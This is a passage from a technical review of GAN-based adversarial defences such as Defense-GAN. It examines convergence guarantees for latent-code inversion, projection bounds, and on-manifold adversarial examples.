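Recent theorems mostly leave this gap open, because they either assume that the search has succeeded or concern a different search. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) covers generators that end in a sigmoid, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 and is closer to practice than a final ReLU. It proves exact recovery from noiseless random measurements, but only if the search finds an exact minimiser and every pixel in the image stays some distance from pure black and pure white. MNIST digits fit this last condition poorly because their images are mostly black background.

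*Recovery Guarantees of Unsupervised Neural Networks for Inverse Problems* (2024) analyses gradient descent on the weights of an untrained network rather than on a latent code. Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, extend such guarantees to searches with momentum. These results are more relevant to the variant by Ilyas and colleagues that fits an untrained network to a photograph than to GAN inversion. Diffusion models have even less theory. *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* (2025) describes a rigorous account as largely absent, and proves one of its main results for mixtures of simple Gaussian distributions.

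### Where trained generators differ

Trained weights are not independent, because training adjusts them to one another. Hand and Voroninski cite evidence that trained weights can look Gaussian, but their condition requires the rows to be spread evenly, which a histogram of individual weights does not show. Checking the condition may also be impractical. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether different inputs always give different outputs is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer, and so probably infeasible in general.

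Image generators also differ from the theory in architecture, since they usually have biases and convolutional layers. Hand (2018) notes that Ma, Ayaz and Karaman extended the guarantees to convolutional networks, but biases affect the argument for checking −z. With biases or a final sigmoid, doubling the code no longer doubles the image, and there is no reason to expect a bad point at −s·z*. In a GAN trained on digits, z and −z may simply produce two unrelated digits, in which case checking −z is little more than an extra random guess. StyleGAN departs further from the theory because its style codes enter at every layer.

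The input is also never exactly in the generator's range, and attacked images deviate from the range by far more than the permitted noise. Hand and Voroninski left the case of images outside the range as an open problem, and suggested that solving it could help explain why generative models protect against adversarial examples.

Defense-GAN uses a trained generator, and on clean MNIST digits it improves slowly with extra restarts. This suggests that some digits have many wrong codes in different places. If the loss had the shape that these theorems describe, the only bad point would be opposite the true code, and one start with the −z check would be enough for a clean image. Guarantees for trained generators therefore have to assume something about the path of the search, such as a local error bound.

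## Convergence guarantees for trained generators

For random generators, the shape of the loss can be derived from the weights. No one has done this for a trained image generator, so in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) instead assume that the gradient never becomes too small along the path of gradient descent. Under this assumption, they prove that gradient descent converges linearly to the correct latent code. Their theorem covers both plain GAN inversion and the joint method, which fits an attack dictionary along with the latent code.

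### The local error bound

In plain inversion the loss is f(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖₂², and z* is a code that produces x exactly. The local error bound holds with constant μ > 0 if every code z on the path satisfies

‖∇f(z)‖₂ ≥ μ‖z − z*‖₂.

So the gradient can approach zero only as the search approaches z*. If the search converges to any other point, the gradient there is zero but the distance to z* is not, so no positive μ satisfies the bound. The bound is local and covers only the codes that the search visits, so the loss can violate it elsewhere.

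It is not enough for the loss to have a downhill direction at every step. Take the four-pixel ReLU generator from the previous section, whose true code is (1, 1), and start at (−0.5, 1) with a step size of 0.25. Each step halves z₁:

| Steps taken | z₁ | Size of gradient | Distance to z* | Gradient ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.22 |
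| 5 | −0.016 | 0.031 | 1.016 | 0.031 |
| 10 | −0.0005 | 0.001 | 1.0005 | 0.001 |

The loss falls at every step and the gradient never quite reaches zero, but the search ends at (0, 1) and the ratio in the last column shrinks towards zero, so no single positive μ works for the whole path.

### The theorem

In the joint method the unknowns are z and the dictionary coefficients c, so the gradients and distances in the bound cover both. The first theorem leaves out the penalty on c and assumes three things:

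- The problem is realisable, meaning that some z* and c* reproduce the input exactly: x' = G(z*) + D·c*.
- The generator's activation function is twice differentiable. The sigmoid qualifies, as do smooth variants of ReLU such as softplus. ReLU itself does not, because it has a kink at zero.
- The local error bound holds along the path.

Each step then multiplies the squared error, ‖z − z*‖₂² + ‖c − c*‖₂², by at most

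1 − 4η²μ²(3/4 − ηρ/2) + 4ην.

As before, η is the step size. The largest curvature ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, and the negative curvature ν is the absolute value of its most negative eigenvalue. The term with μ is the progress a step makes, and the term with ν is how much of that progress negative curvature can undo. Plain inversion is the special case in which c is always zero, and it converges at the same rate.

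The step size can be at most 3/(2ρ) and at most 1/(4ν), and the factor has to come out below 1. Some step size achieves this only if μ is greater than about 1.9√(ρν). The trade-off is easier to see with η = 1/ρ, which turns the factor into

1 − (μ/ρ)² + 4ν/ρ.

The theorem's condition depends only on the ratios between μ, ν and ρ. The gradient cannot grow faster than the curvature allows, so μ can't exceed ρ. Even in the best case, then, the theorem applies only if ν is at most 28% of ρ.

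The proof also requires a minimum step size, which is unusual. As η shrinks, the progress term shrinks as η² but the negative-curvature term shrinks only as η, so the negative-curvature term outweighs the progress term when steps are very small. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that large steps are the useful ones in practice. The minimum looks like a limitation of the proof, since small steps do not normally make gradient descent less reliable.

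The published algorithm for the joint method computes the new z and the new c from the old values of both, so a single gradient step updates the pair together. This matters for implementation because the proof relies on it.

### The proof in three steps

Write Δ for the error before a step, g for the gradient and Δ⁺ = Δ − ηg for the error afterwards.

1. Limits on the curvature force the gradient to point at least roughly away from the solution, so that a step against it goes roughly towards the solution: Δ·g ≥ 2η(1 − ηρ/2)‖g‖² − ν‖Δ⁺‖². The last term is the allowance for negative curvature.
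2. Expanding the square gives ‖Δ⁺‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2ηΔ·g + η²‖g‖². Inserting the first inequality and collecting terms gives (1 − 2ην)‖Δ⁺‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4η²(3/4 − ηρ/2)‖g‖².
3. The local error bound replaces ‖g‖² with μ²‖Δ‖², which leaves only errors on both sides. Dividing by 1 − 2ην adds at most 4ην to the factor, because ην is at most ¼.

The first inequality, which Thaker and colleagues call almost co-coercivity, is the reason for assuming a smooth activation. At a ReLU kink, the slope of the loss can drop suddenly, which amounts to infinite negative curvature. They call an extension to ReLU nontrivial for this reason.

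As stated, the plain-inversion theorem covers almost no attacked image, because the generator would have to reproduce x' exactly, including the perturbation. But the three steps of the argument require only the gradient, not the loss, to be zero at z*, so the argument also works for an image outside the generator's range if z* now stands for the code of the closest generated image. However, a large perturbation can raise ν, because the remaining mismatch multiplies the generator's curvature in the Hessian. The search also converges to the projection of x', which may differ from the clean image.

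### How many steps the theorem promises

Suppose ρ = 1, ν = 0.01, μ = 0.5 and η = 1. The factor is

1 − 4 × 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.5) + 0.04 = 0.79,

and about 30 steps cut the squared error a thousandfold. Now set μ to 0.013 and remove the negative curvature altogether. The factor becomes 0.999831, and the same reduction takes about 41,000 steps. Defense-GAN typically runs 200. The value ρ = 1 is chosen for illustration, to make the ratios easy to read.

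The second figure is a loose worst-case bound. If the loss were exactly quadratic, with curvatures between 0.013 and 1, gradient descent with the same step size would need only about 264 steps. The theorem's bound is much larger because its factor depends on the square of μ/ρ. With μ = 0.013, the guarantee also no longer holds for any ν above about 0.00005, whatever the step size.

Such a small ratio is plausible. Near an exact solution, the curvature in each latent direction is twice the square of how far the image moves per unit change in the code. The last part of a search usually runs along the least sensitive direction, so μ/ρ is at most roughly the square of the ratio of the lowest sensitivity to the highest. A value of 0.013 corresponds to a generator whose least sensitive direction moves the image 11% as far as its most sensitive one. If some direction does not change the image at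 all, μ is zero.

### Smoothing the four-pixel generator

The theorem requires a smooth activation, so it is worth checking what smoothing does to the search that got stuck. Replace each ReLU in the four-pixel generator with the softplus function

log(1 + e^(10t)) / 10,

which never differs from ReLU by more than 0.07. The trap disappears. For every z₁ below 1 the loss now falls as z₁ rises, and likewise for z₂, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 reaches the true code from any start.

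But the theorem does not cover most of these searches. Over all starts, μ is about 0.50 and ρ is about 2, so the theorem requires ν to be at most 0.035. The actual ν is about 3.3, more than 90 times that limit, because the loss bends sharply near z₁ = 0, where ReLU had a kink. A sharper softplus would be closer to ReLU and bend even more.

If the search starts with both latent numbers above 0.5, it never crosses the bend. The theorem then applies and, with η = 0.5, predicts that each step removes about 98% of the squared error. In this example, the theorem describes convergence well once the search is near the solution, but it doesn't cover how the search gets there. Defense-GAN uses random restarts for that.

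### Measured values of μ

Thaker and colleagues checked the bound using single-layer generators, some with random weights and some without. They constructed realisable problems, with attacks on a fixed two-class classifier, so that they knew z* and c* and could compute μ exactly. With random weights, the search reached the solution for all ten test examples. They report average μ values of 0.013, 0.64, 1.07 and 2.17.

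The networks in the check use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero but still has a kink, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also depends on the smallest ratio on the path, and an average of 0.64 can include ratios close to zero at some steps. The averages alone don't give a convergence rate either, because the rate depends on the ratio between μ and ρ, and a μ of 2.17 implies only that ρ is at least 2.17.

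A positive μ is also less informative than it seems, because any search that gets closer to z* by a fixed share at every step satisfies the bound automatically. If each step leaves at most 90% of the distance, it must have covered at least 10% of it, so

η‖∇f(z)‖₂ ≥ 0.1‖z − z*‖₂,

and μ is at least 0.1/η. Measuring μ on paths that converged is therefore close to observing that they converged. The assumption and the conclusion are nearly the same statement, and what the theorem adds is that, if negative curvature is small enough, a large gradient guarantees progress.

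### The case for assuming the bound

Thaker and colleagues present the bound as a conjecture about trained generators and call their analysis an initial step. They leave proving the bound for particular classes of networks to future work.

One argument for the bound is a corollary stating that the weight distribution condition, which wide random layers satisfy, implies it. The corollary has two gaps. It assumes the starting code is outside a small region around the true code, but a successful search has to enter that region, and the bound must hold there too. It also relies on the theorem that assumes a smooth activation, whereas the weight distribution condition concerns ReLU layers. The conclusion is still plausible, since Huang and colleagues proved linear convergence for such networks by another method. However, the conclusion concerns weights that behave like random ones.

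One argument that the loss is benign is that GAN inversion works well in practice. This is reasonable evidence for searches that start from a good encoder or keep the best of many runs, but poor evidence for a single random start. Defense-GAN needed many restarts even on clean MNIST digits, so many single runs must have been heading for the wrong code. A path that ends at the wrong code cannot satisfy the bound.

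### When the dictionary can explain everything

The joint method can also have many solutions, a problem that even a perfect search would not solve. The MNIST attack dictionary has 6,000 columns for only 784 pixels. If the columns span the whole space of pixel values, then for every latent code there is a coefficient vector c that brings the loss to exactly zero. When the input is an attacked 8, a generated 3 plus a suitable combination of perturbations then fits it as well as the correct 8 does. The theorem guarantees convergence to a solution, but this does not identify the clean image when every digit is part of some solution.

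In the two-dimensional example used earlier for the joint method, the attacker moved the clean image from (3, 0) to (3.6, 0.8), and a dictionary with the single column (0.6, 0.8) recovered z = 3. Now add a second column, (1, 0). The equations become

z + 0.6c₁ + c₂ = 3.6 and 0.8c₁ = 0.8,

so c₁ = 1 and z + c₂ = 3. Any z will do. Suppose the search starts from ordinary inversion, with z = 3.6 and c = 0. Gradient descent on a linear problem converges to the solution nearest its starting point, which is z = 3.3, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −0.3. The loss is zero, convergence is linear, and every assumption of the theorem holds with this endpoint as the solution. The image is still wrong, by half as much as the projection was.

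The endpoint also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the second column to (2, 0) doesn't change what the dictionary can produce, but it moves the answer from 3.3 to 3.48.

The real columns span pixel space if they are varied enough, which the defender can check by computing the rank of D. If the rank is 784, the unpenalised theorem is no reason to trust the recovered image. A large dictionary can also slow the search, because D adds curvature to the loss. A single column with an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, the most that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows, makes ρ at least 141 unless the defender rescales the column.

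### Convergence with the penalty

The penalty on c selects among these solutions. In the two-dimensional example, with each column as its own block and λ = 0.1, the minimum is at c₁ = 0.92 and z = 3.05. The second column's coefficient, c₂, is zero because the generator can match the horizontal coordinate without a penalty. The value of z is close to the true 3 but not exact, because the penalty shrinks c₁ and z increases to compensate. A λ above 1.28 would also set c₁ to zero, which gives the ordinary projection, z = 3.6.

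Thaker and colleagues prove a separate theorem for the penalised search. Write F for the penalised loss and F* for its minimum. In place of the local error bound, they assume a proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which compares the gradient with the excess loss instead of the distance to the solution. At every step, the squared gradient in z plus a matching measure of the improvement available in c must be at least μ₂(F − F*), for some positive constant μ₂. If the penalty is convex and η = 1/ρ, each step multiplies F − F* by at most

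1 − μ₂/(2ρ).

The appendix gives the factor as 1 − μ₂/ρ, which would roughly halve the number of steps, but the assumption as written supports only the slower rate, with factor 1 − μ₂/(2ρ). By the definition of ρ, one step lowers F by at least 1/(2ρ) times the quantity that the assumption bounds, and so by at least μ₂/(2ρ) times the excess.

More importantly, this theorem guarantees only that the loss F approaches its minimum, not that the code is correct. Two codes that produce different digits can have nearly the same F, and even the exact minimiser is generally not the clean image, as the 3.05 above illustrates. The theorem can therefore cope with a large dictionary but does not guarantee recovery. The theorem that does guarantee recovery leaves out the penalty that a large dictionary needs.

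### Earlier guarantees without random weights

Thaker and colleagues describe their analysis as the first that does not assume random or nearly random weights. At least two earlier papers had dropped that assumption, though for different algorithms.

Latorre Gómez, Eftekhari and Cevher (2019), in *Fast and Provable ADMM for Learning with Generative Priors*, treat the reconstructed image w and the code z as separate unknowns. Their method takes turns improving w, improving z and raising the price of any mismatch between w and G(z). The main assumption is near-isometry, that for some positive constants a and b and all pairs of codes,

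a‖z − z'‖₂ ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z')‖₂ ≤ b‖z − z'‖₂.

Distant latent codes must give clearly different images. A generator that draws a circle, G(z) = (sin z, cos z) for z from 0 to 2π, violates this condition. The codes 0.01 and 6.27 lie at opposite ends of the latent space, but their images are only about 0.02 apart.

Latorre Gómez and colleagues prove that near-isometry holds for ordinary feedforward generators on a bounded set of codes if no layer is narrower than the one before and the activation is smooth and strictly increasing. The weights may first need an arbitrarily small change. This improves on results for random weights because it covers trained ones, but it only shows that a is positive, not that it is large enough to be useful. Their fast rate also requires the generator to be very smooth compared with a². The method converges linearly to a neighbourhood of a solution, but the theorem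 does not cover its behaviour inside that neighbourhood.

This theorem is useful to a defender because it does not require the generator to reproduce the input exactly. Latorre Gómez and colleagues name Defense-GAN's objective as a case it covers.

Nguyen, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics*, add random noise to each gradient step so that the search can escape from bad points. They assume a condition called strong smoothness. For plain inversion of an image G(z*), it amounts to

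½∇f(z)·(z − z*) ≥ α‖z − z*‖₂² − γ,

with α positive and γ zero or more. If γ is zero, the gradient must be at least 2α times the distance to z*, which is the local error bound with μ = 2α, for every starting point. A positive γ weakens this. Within a distance of √(γ/α) of the solution, the condition no longer restricts the gradient at all.

This makes their experiment the closest thing to a test of the bound on trained GANs. They drew 500 pairs of random codes for each of the convolutional generators, which were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and fitted α and γ. α was positive in every case, but on any finite set of pairs a large enough γ makes the condition true for any α, so the result means little without a small γ. Random pairs of codes also tend to be far apart, so the test provides little evidence about codes close to the solution.

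The convergence proof is also weak in practice. The number of steps is polynomial in the latent dimension, but it is also inversely proportional to the fourth power of a constant that measures how easily the search can move between regions. Nguyen and colleagues can only prove a lower bound on this constant that is exponentially small in the latent dimension. With 20 latent dimensions, if the constant were e⁻²⁰, it would multiply the number of steps by about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

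The noise may still be worth adding to a Defense-GAN search, and it takes almost no extra computation. In a comparison on reconstructing images from a reduced set of measurements, noisy gradient descent gave better reconstructions overall than ordinary gradient descent. Both methods used the same starting codes and 2,000 steps, with no restarts. The comparison did not include attacks on a classifier.

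*GAN Based Projector for Faster Recovery With Convergence Guarantees* (2019) proves fast recovery from linear measurements, but it assumes the defender already has a network that approximately projects images onto the generator's range, which is the step that needs a guarantee. Shah, Hyder and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Convergent Algorithms for Solving Inverse Problems Using Generative Models*, prove linear convergence only for certain generator architectures.

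### Work since 2023

No later work appears to have proved the local error bound for a trained GAN. The nearest evidence comes from the decoders of latent diffusion models, which turn a compressed code into an image much as a generator does. Hong, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Decoder Inversion in Latent Diffusion Models*, invert them without gradients, by repeating

z ← z − η(Enc(G(z)) − Enc(x)),

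where G is now the decoder and Enc is the encoder trained alongside it. The bracket takes the place of the gradient. They prove that it shrinks to zero if, at every step on the path, its product with the remaining error z − z* is at least a fixed positive multiple of its own squared length. This is co-coercivity, the property that the first step of the proof by Thaker and colleagues establishes approximately.

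Hong and colleagues measured co-coercivity on three trained models, with and without momentum, using 100 instances each time. Most instances satisfied the condition at every step, and those that satisfied it more strongly converged better. So a condition along the search path can hold for large trained networks, in most cases. But the evidence for GAN inversion is indirect. Co-coercivity concerns the direction of each step, while the local error bound sets a minimum for its size. Hong and colleagues also measured the condition against the point the search reached after 300 steps, not against the true code, so a search that settled on a wrong code could still satisfy it. Their searches started from the output of an encoder trained to invert the decoder, which is a much better start than a random code.

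Guarantees for other latent searches are weaker. *DiLO* (2026), which optimises the latent code of a diffusion model, proves only that the gradient of its loss tends to zero. The four-pixel search that ended at (0, 1) would also satisfy this condition. The proof covers gradient descent with a fixed step size, but the experiments use the optimisers Adam and AdamW. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still lists the nonconvex search over latent codes among the limitations of generative models for recovering images.

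A developer can at least measure how often the search succeeds on a particular generator by drawing a random code z*, generating G(z*), running the search from a new starting point, and checking whether it recovers the same image. Comparing images is safer than comparing codes because several codes may produce the same image. The success rate of a single start also gives a first estimate of how many restarts the defence needs, though real photographs will be harder to recover than generated images.

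## Why an accurate projection can still carry the wrong label

Even if the search always returns the generated image closest to its input, whether the label is correct still depends on how far the perturbation can move that image and how the classifier labels generated images.

### The projection bound

Write P(x) for the generated image closest to x, and measure all distances in the ℓ2 norm. The clean image is within r of the generator's range, and the perturbation moves it by at most ε. That limits how far the projection can move:

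1. The clean image x is at most r from P(x), so x' is at most r + ε from P(x).
2. P(x') is the closest generated image to x', so it is also at most r + ε from x'.
3. The route from P(x) to x, then to x' and finally to P(x') therefore has a length of at most r + ε + (r + ε).

So

‖P(x') − P(x)‖₂ ≤ 2r + 2ε.

Let the margin m be the distance from P(x) to the nearest generated image with a different label. The bound guarantees that the attack leaves the label unchanged only if 2r + 2ε is less than m, or equivalently if

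ε < m/2 − r.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that when the generator's representation error r is zero, the defence withstands any perturbation shorter than half the margin m. A nonzero r lowers this limit to m/2 − r, so there is no guarantee when r exceeds m/2.

Ilyas and colleagues derived a slightly tighter bound for their method, which rejects inputs too far from the range. If the rejection threshold is r, step 2 gives r instead of r + ε, and the total falls to 2r + ε. This bound holds even when the search fails, because it requires only that both reconstructions be within r of their inputs. But a threshold below r would also reject some clean images.

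With r = 2 and ε = 2, the two projections can be 8 apart, nearly as far as an MNIST digit moves when every pixel changes by 0.3. Without a defence, the classifier would receive an image only 2 away from the clean one. In return, the defender needs the classifier to be constant only over nearby generated images, instead of over every nearby image.

### Random noise and chosen noise

A linear generator shows how much a projection can remove. Let G(z) = Uz, where U has 784 rows (one per pixel) and 100 columns at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The range is a flat 100-dimensional surface. If the clean image lies on it, the projection of x + δ is

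x + UUᵀδ,

so the clean image survives intact, and so does the part of δ that lies along the surface. The table shows how much remains of a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2, where energy means the squared norm.

| Perturbation | Energy kept | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| perpendicular to the range | 0% | 0 |
| random direction | about 13% | 0.71 |
| equal change to every pixel, with signs copied from a direction in the range | at least about 64% | at least 1.6 |
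| within the range | 100% | 2 |

The figure for random noise is 100/784, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so an attacker drawing random directions would almost never keep even 20% of the energy. The third row describes an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, who usually can't stay exactly within the range. Assuming the entries of the chosen direction are roughly Gaussian, this attacker can keep most of the energy by copying their signs.

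Near any given point, a curved generator behaves approximately like this linear one. As *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) notes, the derivatives of G(z) with respect to the latent variables span the directions that run along the range at that point. An attacker who has the generator can compute these directions.

Guarantees about denoising therefore do not carry over to attacks. In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove that inverting a generator with random weights cuts the energy of Gaussian noise to about k/n of its original value, where k is the number of latent numbers and n is the number of pixels. This figure omits factors that grow with the number of layers and, slowly, with n. They also tested trained networks with 10 and 20 latent numbers on MNIST, and the error again grew in proportion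 to k/n times the noise energy. The network with 10 latent numbers let through about half as much noise as the one with 20, but it reproduced clean digits less accurately. The same trade-off arises between StyleGAN's W and W+ latent spaces.

Heckel and colleagues' proof for a related case, an autoencoder, relies on the noise being random. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, its outputs lie on a large but finite collection of flat k-dimensional surfaces. Noise drawn independently of the weights has only a small component along any one surface, and there are too few surfaces for one to match the noise by chance. An attacker who reads the weights first can choose δ to lie along the surface that contains the image. Heckel and colleagues note that an earlier bound, which allows arbitrary noise, does not guarantee any reduction.

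### How the projection can jump

Projecting onto a flat surface never moves two images further apart, so in the linear example the projections of x and x' differ by at most ε. They can differ by more than ε when the range is curved.

A generator's range could be shaped like a hairpin, with two long parallel arms 1 unit apart, joined at one end. In this example, the generator produces 4s along the lower arm and 9s along the upper one. A clean 4 that the generator can't quite reproduce lies between the arms, 0.45 above the lower one and 0.55 below the upper one, so its projection is a 4. Moving this image up by 0.06 makes the upper arm closer, and the projection becomes a 9. The output has moved by 1 unit, almost the full 2 × (0.45 + 0.06) = 1.02 that the bound allows. The latent codes of the two projections may be at opposite ends of the latent space.

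The reconstruction error rises only from 0.45 to 0.49, so an alarm based on it would probably not go off. Derivatives at the clean image don't reveal the jump either, because the projection moves smoothly until it switches arms. An attack that follows gradients could therefore miss a perturbation that a cruder search would find.

Such a small change is enough because of representation error. If the clean 4 lay exactly on the lower arm, the attacker would have to move it by half a unit.

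### Adversarial examples in the range

An attacker can also choose a generated image that the classifier gets wrong, which leaves the projection with nothing to remove. In their definition of such examples, Stutz and colleagues require that the classifier return the wrong label while the original label remains the most probable one under the true distribution of images, which excludes turning a 5 into a real 6.

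To find them, they perturbed the latent code instead of the pixels. Starting from the code z of a test image, they searched for a change ζ, with no entry larger than 0.3, that maximised the classifier's loss on G(z + ζ). They trained a separate generator for each class to keep the search from drifting into another class. The attack worked on their synthetic letters and on handwritten characters, clothing and faces, although the faces were often unrealistic because the generator was poor.

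Their most useful finding came from varying the classifier's training set from 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, the latent attack succeeded less often, while ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. The link was clear for letters and handwritten characters and weaker for clothing. They conclude that examples in the generator's range are ordinary classification errors. A more accurate classifier has fewer of these errors, but low test error doesn't rule out an attack, because it measures mistakes on randomly drawn images and an attacker searches for the nearest mistake.

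Defense-GAN uses a single generator for all classes. With this kind of generator, the limit on ζ had to be cut to 0.1, and some examples still crossed into another class. A defender will therefore encounter generated images that have no clear correct label.

The effect can be large on photographs. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a StyleGAN on ten broad classes from ImageNet and replaced every photograph with its reconstruction, so that r was exactly zero. An ordinary classifier labelled 74.72% of these images correctly, but only 0.26% after an attack that changed each entry of the style code by at most 0.02. Adversarial training on pixel perturbations raised that only to 7.23%, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that such training leaves out directions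 along the manifold. However, the attack limited changes to the style code rather than the pixels, so the attacked images may differ from the originals by more than a normal pixel budget would allow.

Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest change in pixel space that altered the classifier's label, with and without requiring the changed image to stay in the generator's range. Their generator was DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 latent variables. The table gives the size of change that was enough to alter the label for a quarter of the generated images, as a share of the typical image's norm.

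| Classifier | Any perturbation | Within the range |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet (small network) | 0.39% | 3.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.023% | 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.020% | 0.59% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% |

An attacker who stays in the generator's range needs a larger perturbation, up to 30 times as large on CIFAR-10, but it is still tiny. For a photograph with colour values around 0.5, a change of 0.59% is about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. However, the experiment counts any change of label, and DCGAN's imitations of CIFAR-10 are probably often too vague for either label to be right. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes a different kind of example on CIFAR-10, where an attack confined to an estimate of the manifold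 made visible, meaningful changes that turned a plane into a bird.

### A connected range joins separate classes

No classifier can have a large margin everywhere on a connected range. The image changes gradually along a straight line from a latent code that produces a 3 to one that produces an 8, but the label has to switch somewhere. The generated images just before and just after the switch are nearly identical but have different labels, so the margin m is practically zero there. The only open question is how many clean images project close to such a point.

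Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that some generators cannot avoid producing images that lie between classes. They assume that each class lies on its own manifold, surrounded by some noise, and that the classes are far enough apart for the noise not to bridge the gap. For a suitable density threshold, the images at or above it then form separate regions, none of which contains two classes. The generator's latent codes come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and a standard GAN uses just one. If the mixture has fewer components than the data has separate manifolds, no continuous generator can reproduce the right number of regions, however long it trains. Some image is therefore above the threshold under the generator's distribution but below it under the real one, and the search can return that image.

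The assumption that a clear gap separates the classes fits images of cats and lorries better than handwritten digits, since some real digits lie between a 4 and a 9.

They tested the idea on points in a plane, arranged as two interlocking half-moons, three spirals or two concentric circles. One type of generator used one Gaussian fewer than there were classes. The other had a Gaussian for each class and learned each class separately. They moved points 0.2 away from their curve, at right angles to it, ran the inversion, and measured how far the output ended from the original point:

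| Data | Too few Gaussians | One Gaussian per class |
|---|---|---|
| half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few Gaussians, the defence left points on average at least three times as far from their original positions as the attack had. Using as many Gaussians as classes cut this error by more than 70%, but on the spirals the defence's output was still further from the original point than the attacked point was.

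The table probably overstates the effect of topology. These generators map two latent numbers to two coordinates and can reproduce any point in the plane, so r is zero. The projection bound would then keep the result of an exact search within 0.4 of the original, so averages above 0.4 suggest that many searches ended in the wrong place. Jang and colleagues report failures from both bad starting points and outputs that lie between the classes. Their class-by-class version also starts a search on every class, which helps with bad starting points whatever the shape of the generator's range.

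Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, put a number on the images in the gap. Let b be the furthest that an image can move per unit change in the latent code. Suppose that half of the generated images belong to one class and that every other class is at least h away. Their theorem then implies that the share of generated images in the gap is at least

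Φ(h/b) − ½,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. If b is ten times h, at least 4% of generated images belong to no class. If b is a hundred times h, the minimum falls to 0.4%. So a generator can make these images rare by changing very steeply between classes, but Salmona and colleagues point out that common methods of stabilising GAN training work by limiting that steepness. In their experiments, diffusion models did not seem to have this problem.

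The rarity of gap images only partly protects a defender. They occupy a small part of the latent space, but the search minimises distance to x', so it will return a gap image if that is the closest one.

### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues go further and show that if images come from a smooth generator, many of them must be close to a change of label, whatever the classifier. They assume that the latent code is a standard Gaussian vector and that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest case means that b is finite. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then the share of images with a margin of at most t is at least

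1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(t/b)²/2).

For t = b this is 24%, and for t = 2b it is 83%.

Suppose a classifier splits the Gaussian latent space into two equal halves with a flat boundary through the origin. The distance from a random code to the boundary is the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian variable, which is below 2 for 95% of codes. This distance does not depend on k, while the length of a typical code grows like √k. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other equal split leaves fewer codes near the boundary. The generator maps codes a distance of 2 apart to images at most 2b apart.

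The limit of 2b on the change becomes a smaller fraction of an image's length as the latent dimension grows. If images typically have the same length as their codes and b is 1, a change of 2b is about 20% of an image's length with 100 latent dimensions and 2% with 10,000.

Together with the projection bound, this result limits the guarantee for exact inversion on generated images. The guarantee requires a margin above 2r + 2ε. Once r + ε reaches b, at most 17% of generated images can have a margin that large, however well the defender trains the classifier.

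With DCGAN as the model of the data, the theorem implies that for at least a quarter of images, some perturbation of at most 36% of the typical norm on SVHN, or 10% on CIFAR-10, changes the label. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 6% of the norm for a photograph with values around 0.5. This is below both limits, so the theorem does not rule out an effective defence at normal budgets. The margins in the earlier table are more than ten times smaller than the limits, so most of the weakness of current classifiers has some other cause. A perturbation as large as the limit may also change what the image shows, in which case a different label is correct.

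Fawzi and colleagues extend their limit on average robustness to generators that only approximate the data. The limit then rises by at most the distance between the generated and real distributions. They also conclude that if human vision is robust, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional.

### What projection still takes from the attacker

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, similarly argue that impossibility results need not apply when the data occupy little space. They prove that a classifier can resist ℓ2 perturbations of size ε only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small part of the image space. Conversely, if the classes are concentrated on sets more than 2ε apart, with little overlap, a robust classifier exists. It assigns every image within ε of a class's set to that class,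 which is nearly what an ideal projection would do. The proof does not provide a way to find those sets, and a GAN that joins the classes does not preserve the separation that the proof requires.

Defenders can also argue that much of a classifier's weakness lies off the generator's range. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained on clusters of low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space. They prove that the off-surface perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the space grows, and that it tends to zero in the ℓ∞ norm. The part of the weights that points off the data surface contributes only a harmless constant on clean images, but an attacker can change that contribution by perturbing the image off the surface. The dimension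 estimates in the first section imply that the gap is very large for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and increasing the resolution without adding detail widens it.

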